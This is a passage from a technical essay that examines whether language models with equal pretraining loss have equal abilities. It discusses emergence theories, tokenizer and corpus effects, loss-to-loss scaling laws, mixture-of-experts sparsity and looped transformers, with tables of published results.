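Here ε is the model's excess loss over an ideal predictor, and γ is roughly the share of the corpus that consists of text like the task's. The proof bounds the error in the model's probabilities by its excess loss, then allows for this error being larger on the task's text than elsewhere. The bound holds for any language model, so size and architecture affect it only through loss. It has no threshold, because the second term halves each time the excess loss falls by a factor of four.

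The division by γ comes from the averaging problem. Saunshi and colleagues note that if the task's text makes up 0.1% of the corpus, a model could have an excess loss of 1,000ε on that text and none anywhere else. The guarantee is therefore very weak. Under one of the loss functions they allow, a classifier that ignores its input can get a classification loss of 1. With B = 1 and γ = 0.001, the second term falls below 1 only when the excess loss is under 0.0005 nats, and the Hoffmann formula puts Chinchilla's at about 0.25. A refined version of the theorem replaces γ with a quantity that is close to 1 if the model's errors are similar on all kinds of text. The second term would then be about 0.7 for an excess of 0.25, but this again depends on the errors being similar.

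The experiments support the idea of sentence completion better than they support the bound. The researchers classified the sentiment of sentences from film reviews using the probabilities that a small GPT-2 model gave to at most 30 chosen words. Accuracy was 82.6%, and 85.4% after adding a prompt. However, they used labelled examples to fit the weights on these probabilities, so the result shows that the model's predictions contain information about sentiment, not that the model can answer when asked. The theorem also doesn't rule out thresholds, since a model's actual error can stay flat and then drop suddenly while remaining below the bound.

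*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) addresses the averaging problem by assuming that text mixes skills at random. Each passage requires *k* skills drawn from a long list, and multiple-choice questions test the model's understanding of it. For example, working out who "they" are in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" takes grammar, a grasp of cause and effect, and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations. A person is certain of the answer, so a model that gives the two groups equal probability has an excess loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on the question. The theory assumes that average loss on such questions closely tracks the model's excess pretraining loss.

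Because every passage mixes skills at random, a model that makes few mistakes overall can't be bad at a large share of the skills. Arora and Goyal prove an inequality that makes this exact. With eight skills per passage, it gives the following guarantees for at least 80% of skills:

| Passages with mistakes | Mistakes on passages that need a given skill |
|---|---|
| 20% | At most 56% |
| 10% | At most 31% |
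| 5% | At most 17% |

The guarantee improves steadily as the model makes fewer mistakes. When the excess loss halves, the guarantee that held for single skills holds for pairs of skills, and when it halves again, it holds for groups of four. In the Hoffmann formula, making both the model and its dataset ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss. With 10,000 skills, there are far more groups of eight than any corpus could contain, so a model that handles most of them must be combining skills in ways that don't appear in its training data.

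Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence", since performance on most tasks improves gradually with scale. Their analysis applies only once the model answers some passages without mistakes, and they connect this threshold to the first signs of improvement on tests. But a model need not start learning at the point where the proof begins to apply. The theorem also covers most skills but doesn't specify which ones. If the guarantee holds for 80% of 10,000 skills, the model could still perform at chance on the other 2,000, which could include multiplication.

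Both theories give reason to expect that language models with lower loss will be more capable in general. Only the quantization model predicts the loss at which a particular ability appears, and it needs much stronger assumptions to do so.

### A recall task with two thresholds

In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, transformers of four sizes acquired each ability at nearly the same loss. The data was simple enough for the best possible predictions to be known. Each sequence is a series of lists of five numbers, in which multiplying each list by the same matrix gives the next. A training example interleaves pieces of several sequences, with a label before each piece identifying its sequence. When a label comes up again, the model has to resume that sequence where it stopped. The labels change from one example to the next, so the model can't memorize them.

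Resuming a sequence takes two abilities. To predict the first list after the label, the model can identify the earlier sequence only from the label. To predict the second list, it can also use the first list to identify that sequence. The model becomes able to predict the second list when loss falls to slightly above 0.1, and the first when loss falls to about 0.065.

The two abilities are separate. When the researchers replaced a sequence's label with another sequence's, the trained model's prediction of the first list went wrong, but its later predictions hardly changed. For each ability, they also found a small set of internal connections that could produce most of the model's performance, and the two sets did not overlap. So even a single task can have two loss thresholds if it uses two mechanisms.

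The loss here is squared error, not cross-entropy in nats, and the main model has only 2.4 million parameters. All the training sequences come from a fixed library of 40,000, and the larger models overfit, so their loss on new data rose again late in training. The four models also learned from the same kind of data, so the experiment tests only the effect of model size.

The researchers found a similar split in OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, when it translated Spanish sentences into English. When the prompt labeled the languages only as "X" and "Y", accuracy on the first token of the translation jumped after about 50,000 training steps. Accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. The gap disappeared when the prompt named the languages. The model could already translate before the jump, which came when it could tell from two examples that translation was the task.

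### Shared or separate thresholds

In the quantization model, two tests share a threshold only if the last skills they require are the same or close together on the list. The shared threshold near 2.2 in Du and colleagues' results would then be specific to their four tests, and other abilities should appear at other losses.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of several parts of one task during the training of OLMo-2-7B. Each prompt contains made-up words with two endings, such as one for size and one for number. The model sees three of the four possible combinations and must produce the fourth on a new word. If "big" adds "-or" and "many" adds "-nak", then many big "wugs" are "wug-or-nak". The researchers fitted a curve to each behaviour and recorded when the curve crossed a fixed level.

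They reported the crossings in tokens, not loss. The table below adds the loss that the Hoffmann formula gives for a 7-billion-parameter model at each crossing, and the number of tokens at which a 13-billion-parameter model should reach the same loss. The last column shows when OLMo-2-13B actually crossed.

| Behaviour and level | 7B crossing (billion tokens) | Estimated loss | 13B expected (billion tokens) | 13B measured (billion tokens) |
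|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the new word (85%) | 11 | 2.51 | 9 | Not reported |
| Gives the first ending (70%) | 76 | 2.24 | 55 | 34 |
| Writes combinations shown in the prompt (50%) | 224 | 2.15 | 146 | 174 |
| Gives the second ending (70%) | 338 | 2.12 | 210 | 245 |
| Picks the missing combination from four options (25%) | 1,464 | 2.03 | 730 | 1,825 |
| Writes the missing combination (15%) | 3,586 | 2.00 | 1,500 | 8,400 (extrapolated) |

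The crossings are spread over about half a nat, which is strong evidence against one threshold for all abilities. The exact spacing is less informative because the researchers chose the levels and the Hoffmann coefficients come from a different corpus. The model needed more than four times as many tokens to pick the missing combination at better than chance as it did to give both endings separately, so combining the endings seems to be an additional skill.

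The larger model fits the loss explanation less well. If each behaviour appeared at a fixed loss, OLMo-2-13B should need fewer tokens than the smaller model for every behaviour. It did need fewer for the three simpler behaviours measured in both models, but it needed more for the two that involve the missing combination. For picking the right option, the 95% interval is 1,480 to 2,307 billion tokens, well above the expected 730 billion, and using the refitted coefficients would make the expected figure even lower. There was only one run of each size, so differences between runs could be responsible. Still, models that share a curve relating loss to average test scores may not share one for each ability.

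A model can also begin learning the task while its accuracy is still below chance. Models that haven't learned to combine the endings tend to copy the wrong one from the most similar example, which puts their accuracy below the chance level of 25%. Yang and colleagues blocked the model's access to parts of the prompt and found that, between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the requested meaning began to influence the answer more than that example did. This was long before accuracy reached chance.

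A threshold also depends on how the ability is tested, as the lettered and cloze versions of MMLU suggest. In a version with short codes instead of word endings, OLMo-2-7B passed chance on the missing combination after 143 billion tokens, a tenth as many as with word endings. It could write missing combinations at the 15% level before it could write those shown in the prompt at the 50% level, so the parts and the whole did not emerge in the same order as before.

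The same task shows that an ability can appear with almost no change in average loss. Yang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, on ordinary text with 3% replaced by synthetic documents that define endings and then use them. After 50 million tokens, the model wrote 56% of the missing combinations correctly, up from near zero, and it later came close to 100%. Its loss on general text changed by less than 0.001.

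## How the training data changes the link between loss and ability

Replacing 3% of SmolLM2's training text gave the model a new ability but barely changed its average loss. Models with equal loss can therefore differ in ability if their training data differs, which makes it hard to apply the threshold of 2.2 to another family of models. Loss per token also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text and on how predictable the text is, two simpler obstacles that Du and colleagues acknowledge.

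### Converting loss to bits per byte

Bits per byte addresses the first obstacle, because a text has the same number of bytes whatever the tokenizer. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, give the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × loss / ln 2

On the Pile, GPT-2's tokenizer produces 0.29335 tokens per byte. Multiplying a loss in nats per token by this ratio gives nats per byte, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits. A loss of 2.2 nats per token is therefore 0.29335 × 2.2 / 0.693 = 0.93 bits per byte.

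The same loss per token can correspond to quite different losses per byte, depending on the tokenizer. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a study of a contest to build compact language models, reports about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 3.7 for one of 8,192. A loss of 2.2 nats per token is therefore 1.32 bits per byte with the smaller vocabulary and 0.86 with the larger. A model with the smaller vocabulary would need a loss of about 1.4 nats per token to predict text as well as one with the larger vocabulary does at 2.2. Converting Du and colleagues' threshold to bits per byte would require the number of bytes per token in their corpus, a fifth of which is Chinese, where one character usually takes three bytes.

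Converting loss to bits per byte removes most of the tokenizer's effect, but not all of it. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, consider untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Such a model's bits per byte equal the number of tokens per byte times the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary reduces the number of tokens per byte but increases the logarithm. On English web text, the product is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two tokenizers built by different methods, both with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens, give untrained models losses that differ by 0.88 bits per byte.

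Schaeffer and Koyejo also examined 85 trained versions of one network, which differed in tokenizer but learned from the same documents in the same order. Bits per byte on a test's own text correlated only weakly with the score, with coefficients of −0.30 for GSM8K, −0.28 and −0.22 for two programming tests, and +0.02 for a grammar test. Noise explains part of this, since scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs. The models were also similar in size and training, so their losses probably covered a narrow range. The result is a good reason to ignore small differences in bits per byte between tokenizers, but it is weak evidence about the much larger changes in loss over a training run.

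One cause of the mismatch is that part of a model's loss can come from things that don't affect its accuracy. On a multiple-choice question, the loss on the correct answer comes partly from uncertainty about whether the text will continue with any of the options, and partly from uncertainty about which option is correct. Only the second affects accuracy. In 49 released models, a change of tokenizer mostly changed the first. Du and colleagues made a similar point when they objected that all the options can become more likely at once.

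The adjustment for vocabulary size that Du and colleagues suggest is a normalized perplexity, which divides each token's probability by the token's overall frequency. Schaeffer and Koyejo find that this measure isn't neutral either. An earlier study had reported a correlation of 0.989 between it and bits per byte, but the figure fell to 0.057 once they removed a confounder. They also prove that no measure can have all three of the properties one would want:

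- only the true probabilities get the best score
- identical predictions get identical scores
- all untrained models tie

Bits per byte lacks only the last property, which seems the least important for comparing trained models, and it remains the usual choice. *Byte Language Models* (2026), for example, uses it on 18,523 documents from the validation set for OLMo 3, an open language model.

### Some text is easier to predict

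Measuring loss in bits per byte does not remove the second obstacle, which is that some kinds of text are inherently less predictable than others. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing GPT-3's perplexity on different parts of the Pile for this reason.

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues measured these differences in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024). They trained 88 models on each of six corpora, using the same tokenizer and training recipe, and fitted the Hoffmann formula separately for each corpus. The last column of the table applies their coefficients to a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens.

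| Corpus | Main content | Irreducible loss | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Web pages | 2.15 | 2.6 |
| SlimPajama | Web pages, books, papers and code | 2.01 | 2.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational web pages | 2.00 | 2.4 |
| SmolLM Corpus | Educational pages, synthetic textbooks and code | 1.55 | 2.0 |
| ProofPile 2 | Mathematics and scientific papers | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| StarCoder | Computer code | 0.86 | 1.1 |

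A loss of 2.2 is close to the lowest that any model could reach on FineWeb. On StarCoder, the formula predicts a loss below 2.2 for a model with only 20 million parameters trained on 1.6 billion tokens, though such a small model would be very unlikely to pass a law exam.

The same effect occurs when the training data is a mixture. Suppose a developer trains the 1-billion-parameter model on 70% FineWeb-Edu and 30% StarCoder, and it reaches the loss shown in the table on each part. Its average loss is 0.7 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 1.1 ≈ 2.0. This is 0.4 nats lower than its loss when trained on FineWeb-Edu alone, although the model is no better at predicting web pages.

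Developers often add more mathematics and code towards the end of a training run. Because both are easier to predict, the training loss drops as soon as the mixture changes, before the model has learned anything from the new text. On a plot of ability against training loss, this would look like a shift in the threshold.

Measuring every model on one fixed text avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the choice of text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* shows this with models trained on two web-based corpora, C4 and RedPajama. When the researchers measured loss on C4, models from both corpora followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on text in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, the RedPajama models looked better at the same loss on C4, but the C4 models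 looked better at the same loss on the programming text.

The likely reason is that RedPajama contains source code and C4 has very little. Training on code lowers a model's loss on programming languages without helping much on HellaSwag, so at equal loss on code, the RedPajama model is weaker on other tasks. Using the same measure of loss for both models makes their losses comparable, but models with equal loss can still differ in ability.

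### Predicting one loss from another

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a model's loss on its training corpus predicts its loss on other text through a shifted power law:

L₁ ≈ K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁|₀

- L₀ is the model's loss on the corpus it was trained on, and L₁ is the same model's loss on another text. For a test, L₁ is the task loss.
- E₀ is the irreducible loss on the training corpus, so L₀ − E₀ is the part that more training or a larger model could still remove.
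- E₁|₀ is the loss on the other text that would remain even for an unlimited model with unlimited data from the training corpus.
- K sets how much a given excess loss on the training corpus adds to L₁.
- κ sets the curvature. If κ is 1, the relation is a straight line. If it is below 1, L₁ falls faster as L₀ approaches its minimum.

For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the published fits give these task losses:

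| Training loss | HellaSwag (κ = 1.08) | ARC-Easy (κ = 0.36) | MMLU science subjects (κ = 0.53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 2.68 | 4.03 | 3.25 |
| 2.4 | 2.49 | 3.52 | 2.91 |
| 2.2 | 2.31 | 2.83 | 2.49 |

The HellaSwag loss falls by nearly the same amount in each step. On ARC-Easy, a test of simpler school science questions, the loss falls by 0.51 nats in the first step and 0.69 in the second. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that such tasks resemble rare parts of the training text, which only larger or longer-trained models learn to predict. The task loss falls faster in the second step but is never flat, so the law contains no threshold.

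The fits come from models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They also gave good predictions of the losses of six models with 3.3 billion parameters and about 20 times the compute, although the results were noisier on tests than on ordinary text. The irreducible losses are the weakest part of the fits, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe them as fundamentally difficult to estimate.

A law of the same form relates the training losses of two models with the same size and token count but different corpora. It reduces the number of training runs needed to estimate the scaling law for a new corpus. Brandfonbrener and colleagues combined eight runs on a new corpus with existing runs on another, and recovered the new corpus's scaling law almost as accurately as with 88 new runs.

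This law can't simply be used to translate a loss threshold from one corpus to another, because models with corresponding losses have learned different things. A loss of 2.4 on FineWeb-Edu corresponds to about 1.1 on StarCoder, but the fitted minimum for HellaSwag loss is 2.12 after training on FineWeb-Edu and 2.48 after training on StarCoder. If these fits hold, a code model of unlimited size would do no better on HellaSwag than a FineWeb-Edu model with a training loss of 2.4, which takes only about a billion parameters. That is a long extrapolation, but it is not surprising that a model trained on code does worse on HellaSwag.

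### From task loss to errors

Among models with the same task loss, accuracy depends much less on the training corpus. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that models from all six corpora fell roughly on one curve when they plotted the error rate on each test against task loss, but that each corpus had its own curve when they plotted it against training loss. They conclude that the training data affects accuracy mainly through task loss.

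The training corpus mostly changes the relationship between training loss and task loss. The relationship between task loss and accuracy looks similar across corpora, but the evidence is a visual impression from scatter plots, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues say that the similarity may not hold at high task loss, for example on HellaSwag. Chance-level scores are most common in that range, so the similarity is least certain where a threshold would be. Task loss also ignores the probabilities of the wrong options, which help determine accuracy.

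They tried to predict error directly from training loss as well. A power law worked for the average of seven fairly easy tests but failed on harder individual ones, because it predicts ever more errors as loss rises, while a real model can't do much worse than guessing. They therefore combined it with the chance level:

error ≈ softmin(c, K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ + M)

Here c is the error rate from guessing, and M is a fitted constant. The softmin function is close to the smaller of its two arguments and changes smoothly between them. This form improved the fit on HellaSwag and MMLU but may have made it worse on some other tests. It describes the same flat stretch as Du and colleagues' formula, but with a gradual bend instead of a sharp corner.

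### Changing one thing at a time

*LLMs on the Line* tests which features of training shift the curve relating training loss to task loss. The researchers compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing one factor at a time while matching the others as closely as possible. They trained models with up to 420 million parameters and added published ones with up to 20 billion. They also compared transformers with Mamba, an architecture that reads text by updating a compact running summary. They converted losses to bits per byte.

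To measure the effect of each change, they calculated the area between the fitted curves over a range of 2 bits per byte. Dividing that area by 2 gives the average gap:

| What changed | Average gap (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Training data | 0.11 |
| Tokenizer | 0.005 |
| Architecture | 0.01 |
| Model size | 0.01 |
| Context length | 0.01 |
| Optimizer settings | 0.01 |

The researchers found that changing the tokenizer or architecture shifted the curve slightly in some comparisons, while changing model size, context length (how much text the model can take into account at once) or optimizer settings had almost no effect. The training data had at least ten times as much effect as any other factor. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile moved the curve slightly.

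This fits the weak correlations that Schaeffer and Koyejo reported. A tokenizer's effect on the curve can be too small to notice over a whole training run but still matter when the models being compared have nearly the same loss.

The four models below show the effect of data particularly clearly. Each had about 420 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens. Their losses on FineWeb-Edu, which none of them was trained on, were almost equal.

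| Model and training data | FineWeb-Edu loss | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, Pile | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
| Transformer, Pile | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| Transformer, C4 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

The models trained on C4 had lower task loss on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense, while those trained on a version of the Pile without some copyrighted material had lower task loss on ARC-Easy and MMLU, which test academic knowledge. Because each corpus did better on two of the tests, no adjustment to the loss scale could make the two pairs agree on all four.

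The table also shows that the effect of architecture is small only on average. On MMLU, the two C4 models differ by 0.29. Two similar models trained on FineWeb-Edu had the same training loss, 2.90, but their task losses on ARC-Easy were 5.27 for Mamba and 5.73 for the transformer. That gap is larger than the one between C4 and the Pile on the same test. These are single checkpoints, so the differences may be noise, but equal loss on the same data doesn't guarantee equal results on every test. The researchers themselves mention two possible exceptions: sharing parameters between a network's input and output layers, and building a deep network gradually from a shallower one.

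A model's task loss can follow a smooth power law even when the model can't do the task. The Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, yet its task loss on that test followed the power law as closely as on the other tests. The researchers take this as a sign that loss-to-loss laws are useful for studying models. It also means that we can't predict from the laws alone when accuracy will rise above chance.

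### The curve and the point on it

*Small-Scale Experiments* turns these results into a working method. Its principle is that the training data determines the curve relating loss to each ability, and a model's loss determines where it falls on that curve. The scaling law then gives the compute needed to reach that point. If this is right, researchers who keep their data fixed can compare two model designs by loss alone, because the design that needs less compute to reach a given loss also needs less to gain the associated abilities.

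The researchers applied the method to the placement of normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a manageable range and can go before or after each of the network's main operations. Before relying on loss, they plotted accuracy against it on several easy tests and found that both designs followed the same trend. They then compared the losses and concluded that placing the layers before each operation works better as models grow.

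Their appendix shows the same pattern on a wider range of tests. The curve's shape varies greatly between tests, and some curves are noisy or don't improve steadily. But on each test, models of different sizes and training lengths follow the same curve, even when the researchers choose details of the architecture at random. This is good evidence for the single-curve claim, including on tests where nobody could have predicted the curve's shape.

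This study is much weaker support for the threshold claim. All the models were trained on FineWeb-Edu, and the largest had 268 million parameters. Models this small probably score close to chance on a test like MMLU, and their scores would then coincide no matter what determines the ability. The researchers also warn that changing the data breaks the link between loss and ability, so the method can't be used to choose between corpora.

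### A threshold for each corpus and task

The shifted power law shows how a threshold would move with the training data. Suppose accuracy on a test leaves chance level when task loss falls to ℓ*, and that ℓ* is the same for every corpus, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues' plots suggest. Setting L₁ equal to ℓ* and solving for L₀ gives the threshold in pretraining loss:

η = E₀ + ((ℓ* − E₁|₀) / K)^(1/κ)

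Every quantity on the right-hand side except ℓ* depends on the training corpus, and all but E₀ depend on the test. A threshold is therefore specific to both the corpus and the task. If ℓ* is below E₁|₀, there is no threshold, because training on that corpus can't bring the task loss down to ℓ*.

Combining the published fits gives an estimate of the training loss a model needs to reach a given task loss. For a HellaSwag task loss of 2.3, for example, the required training loss is about 2.5 on FineWeb, 2.2 on SlimPajama and FineWeb-Edu, and 1.8 on SmolLM Corpus. No training loss on ProofPile 2 or StarCoder is low enough, because the fitted minimum HellaSwag losses are 2.39 and 2.48, respectively. All six datasets use the same tokenizer, so converting to bits per byte would not bring the thresholds closer together.

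Measuring loss on a shared text changes E₀, but the other constants still depend on the training data. This is consistent with Snell and colleagues' two OpenLLaMA series, whose MMLU thresholds differed (2.32 and 2.23) even when loss was measured on the same text. By the Hoffmann formula, lowering the loss from 2.32 to 2.23 takes almost three times the compute.

The formula also suggests that the shared threshold near 2.2 in Du and colleagues' results may not hold for a different corpus. Adding mathematics to the training text should lower the task loss on GSM8K at a given average loss, but would probably lower it less on the history and law questions in MMLU. Scores on the two tests would then rise above chance at different average losses, even if they had done so at the same loss with the original mixture.

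## Models with equal loss and unequal abilities

Keeping the training data and tokenizer fixed removes the largest known obstacle to comparing models by loss. Even then, two models can reach the same loss but have different abilities if their architectures or training methods differ.

### Equal loss on artificial text

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, set out to produce models with equal loss and unequal abilities. They used artificial text from three sources whose true probabilities they could calculate, so they knew the lowest loss any model could reach. The first source was a randomly generated grammar. The second was a hidden Markov model, which moves through a series of unseen states and emits a token from each. The third, used for more realistic text, was an OPT model restricted to its 2,000 most common tokens. Each source could supply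 unlimited text, which ruled out overfitting.

The networks had up to 730 million parameters and learned to fill in hidden tokens rather than predict the next one. The researchers tested whether a network's internal representations, the numbers it computes for each token, contained information such as which grammatical symbol had produced part of a sentence. In many tests, they left the network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier (a linear probe) on the representations.

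Three changes affected the results while the loss stayed almost the same:

- **Longer training.** Accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling, by 1.6 percentage points on the grammar text and 4.0 on the Markov text.
- **Larger models.** Increasing the size of the network added 6.9 points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the Markov text and 2.0 on the OPT text.
- **A different training method.** The researchers added a training objective designed to spoil the representations without raising the loss. Accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.1% on one grammar task and from 49.2% to 42.3% on another, although the losses were 3.204 and 3.206 nats.

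They also considered an imaginary model whose representation of a sentence is the list of correct probabilities. Its loss is the lowest possible, 3.196 nats, yet a linear probe on that representation scored only 71.2% and 39.7% on the same two tasks, worse than with the spoiled network. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't guarantee useful representations. This is a problem for theories, such as Saunshi, Malladi and Arora's, that derive success on tasks from the accuracy of the predicted probabilities.

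Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Even a perfect model has some loss on each batch of text, so training keeps nudging the parameters after the average loss has settled. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this noise moves a network towards flatter minima. Their measure of curvature was 8.0 for the normally trained network and 19.3 for the spoiled one. A larger network can imitate any smaller one, so its flattest minimum should be at least as flat. But their proof that flatness leads to better results covers only a one-layer network and a toy language of matching brackets.

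### Whether the result applies to prompted models

Du and colleagues argue that this work doesn't undermine their claim because the theory applies only near the lowest possible loss, and today's large models are far from it. They also say that the theory concerns models fine-tuned for a task, whereas their own models answer from a prompt alone.

The distinction between fine-tuning and prompting is important because a prompted model answers only through the probabilities it assigns to tokens, while a linear probe reads the model's internal representations. This is not quite the reason they give. Fine-tuning can't be responsible for all the differences, since some appear with a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged. Two models with identical probabilities give the same answers to every prompt, even if they differ internally. At the lowest possible loss, all models assign the same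 probabilities to text like their training data. Prompting could therefore reveal differences of the kind that Liu and colleagues found only on prompts unlike the training text.

The argument about distance from the minimum therefore counts against Du and colleagues. A model far from the lowest loss still makes many avoidable errors, and two models with the same average loss can make them on different kinds of text. Prompted models can thus differ more at equal loss when they are undertrained. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier case in which larger models learned better from examples in the prompt than smaller models with similar perplexity.

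### More experts, lower loss, worse arithmetic

Du and colleagues trained dense models, in which every parameter helps to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel subnetworks, called experts, in each layer, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters but hardly changes the number active for each token, so the compute per token stays nearly the same.

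In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained many such models on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematical. The models in the main experiments all had 16 layers but differed in layer width, the number of experts per layer (8 to 256) and the number of experts chosen for each token (2 to 16).

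Adding experts lowered pretraining loss on both training and held-out text. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, task loss fell along with pretraining loss, and accuracy rose. On GSM8K, task loss fell at first but rose again as pretraining loss kept falling, and accuracy could also get worse. The same U-shaped curve appeared on GSM-Plus, a collection of variations on GSM8K problems. Models with more active parameters reached a lower task loss before the curve turned upwards.

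This failure differs from a shifted threshold. In Du and colleagues' formula, performance on an emergent ability always improves as loss falls below the threshold, but here a developer who chose the model with the lowest pretraining loss could get one that was worse at mathematics.

The results also depended on sparsity, the share of experts that a token doesn't use. The researchers plotted error rates against pretraining loss for finished models and intermediate checkpoints. The TriviaQA and HellaSwag curves were nearly the same at every level of sparsity, but on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, models that used more experts per token did better at equal loss.

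Nakamura and colleagues tested whether methods applied after pretraining would remove the pattern. They trained the models further on GSM8K problems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to correct answers. Separately, they had each model answer every test question 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods raised scores, but accuracy still rose and then fell as the number of experts increased. Further training on a different set of mathematics problems gave the same result.

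Whether the pattern persists is a little less certain than this suggests. Taking more answers per question reduced the decline in models that used eight experts per token but worsened it in those that used two. The training text also contained GSM8K's training problems and synthetic problems based on them. Without this material, the pattern was the same before reinforcement learning but changed somewhat afterwards. The researchers leave the reason to future work.

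The pattern extends beyond arithmetic. In a second set of models, trained mainly on Python code, extra experts could lower scores on two programming tests even as pretraining loss improved.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest that recalling facts mostly takes storage, which extra experts provide, while reasoning takes computation on each token and enough training for each parameter. When the amount of text is fixed, adding experts leaves less text to train each one. Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. If this explanation is right, more training text would move the peak towards more experts.

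When one model was trained on a trillion tokens, its TriviaQA score rose from 27.9% to 53.5%, while its GSM8K score rose only from 31.8% to 36.3%. But the added text was mostly ordinary web pages, and one model isn't enough to tell whether the peak moved.

Changing the training settings had a similar effect to changing sparsity. Among models with 16 experts, those trained with a lower learning rate or smaller initial weights did better on reasoning at the same training loss, while factual recall hardly changed. This result fits the flatness explanation poorly, because higher learning rates led to flatter minima by the researchers' measure but worse reasoning.

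### Facts against reasoning at equal perplexity

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) compared mixture-of-experts models with dense ones at the same validation perplexity. They trained one collection of models on educational web pages, synthetic textbooks and Wikipedia, and another on mathematical text, with about 65 billion tokens for each. On five tests of factual knowledge, including TriviaQA, the mixture-of-experts models did better than dense models with equal perplexity. On nine common-sense tests and five mathematics tests, the two kinds of model performed about the same.

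Nakamura and colleagues found nearly the reverse, that loss predicted factual recall at every level of sparsity but failed to predict performance on mathematics. In both studies, though, extra experts helped more with facts than with reasoning.

The text used to measure loss may explain part of the disagreement. Jelassi and colleagues measured the perplexity of their mathematical models on mathematical text, which should reflect mathematical ability fairly directly. Nakamura and colleagues used a mixture that was three-quarters non-mathematical text, so extra experts could lower the average loss by storing facts, even if they did not improve mathematical ability. Jelassi and colleagues also used two experts per token throughout and seldom more than 64 experts per layer, so they had less opportunity to see a decline that begins at high sparsity.

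Two artificial tasks help explain why adding experts to a model helps most with recalling facts. In one, models memorized a phone book and then had to give the number for a name. How large a phone book they could learn depended on their total parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model ten times as large. In the other, models had to find the shortest path through an unfamiliar network of 50 points. Extra experts helped little, and success depended mainly on active parameters.

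Jelassi and colleagues also prove that a one-layer model that is too narrow can't solve some path-finding problems, however many experts it has, while a somewhat wider dense model can. The proof doesn't cover models with many layers, so it gives a reason to expect a tradeoff in real language models but doesn't establish one.

### Looping through the same layers

A looped transformer passes text through the same layers several times. This adds computation without adding parameters, the opposite of adding experts. If parameters mainly help with factual recall and computation mainly helps with reasoning, looped models should be better at reasoning than standard models with the same loss.

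Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, tested this with models trained on 250 billion tokens from the Pile. Their standard model had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. They compared it with shallower models, some of which ran their layers once, while others repeated them enough times to match the standard model's computation. The table gives average scores, in per cent, for four groups of tests.

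| Model | Perplexity | Facts from memory | Questions about a passage | Mathematics problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, used once | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, used once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, used twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 8 layers, used once | 8.75 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 17.1 | 33.0 |
| 8 layers, used three times | 8.19 | 8.5 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 55.3 |
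| 4 layers, used once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, used six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

The simple reasoning tests include following a chain of assignments. For example, given that *b* is 2 and *d* equals *b*, the model must find the value of *d*. Such questions need almost no stored knowledge.

Two pairs of models in the table have nearly equal loss. The 12-layer model used once and the 8-layer model used three times differ by 0.004 nats. They score 8.2% and 8.5% on facts from memory, but 35.7% and 55.3% on simple reasoning. The 8-layer model used once and the 4-layer model used six times differ by 0.005 nats. They score 6.3% and 6.7% on facts, but the 4-layer model leads by 7.7 points on mathematics problems and 23.9 on simple reasoning. It is hard to attribute such large differences on simple reasoning to such small differences in loss.

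Saunshi and colleagues also tested each model during training, every 20,000 steps from step 120,000, and plotted its score against log perplexity, which is the same quantity as loss. They fitted a straight line to each model's points. If equal loss meant equal ability, the lines for looped and ordinary models would coincide.

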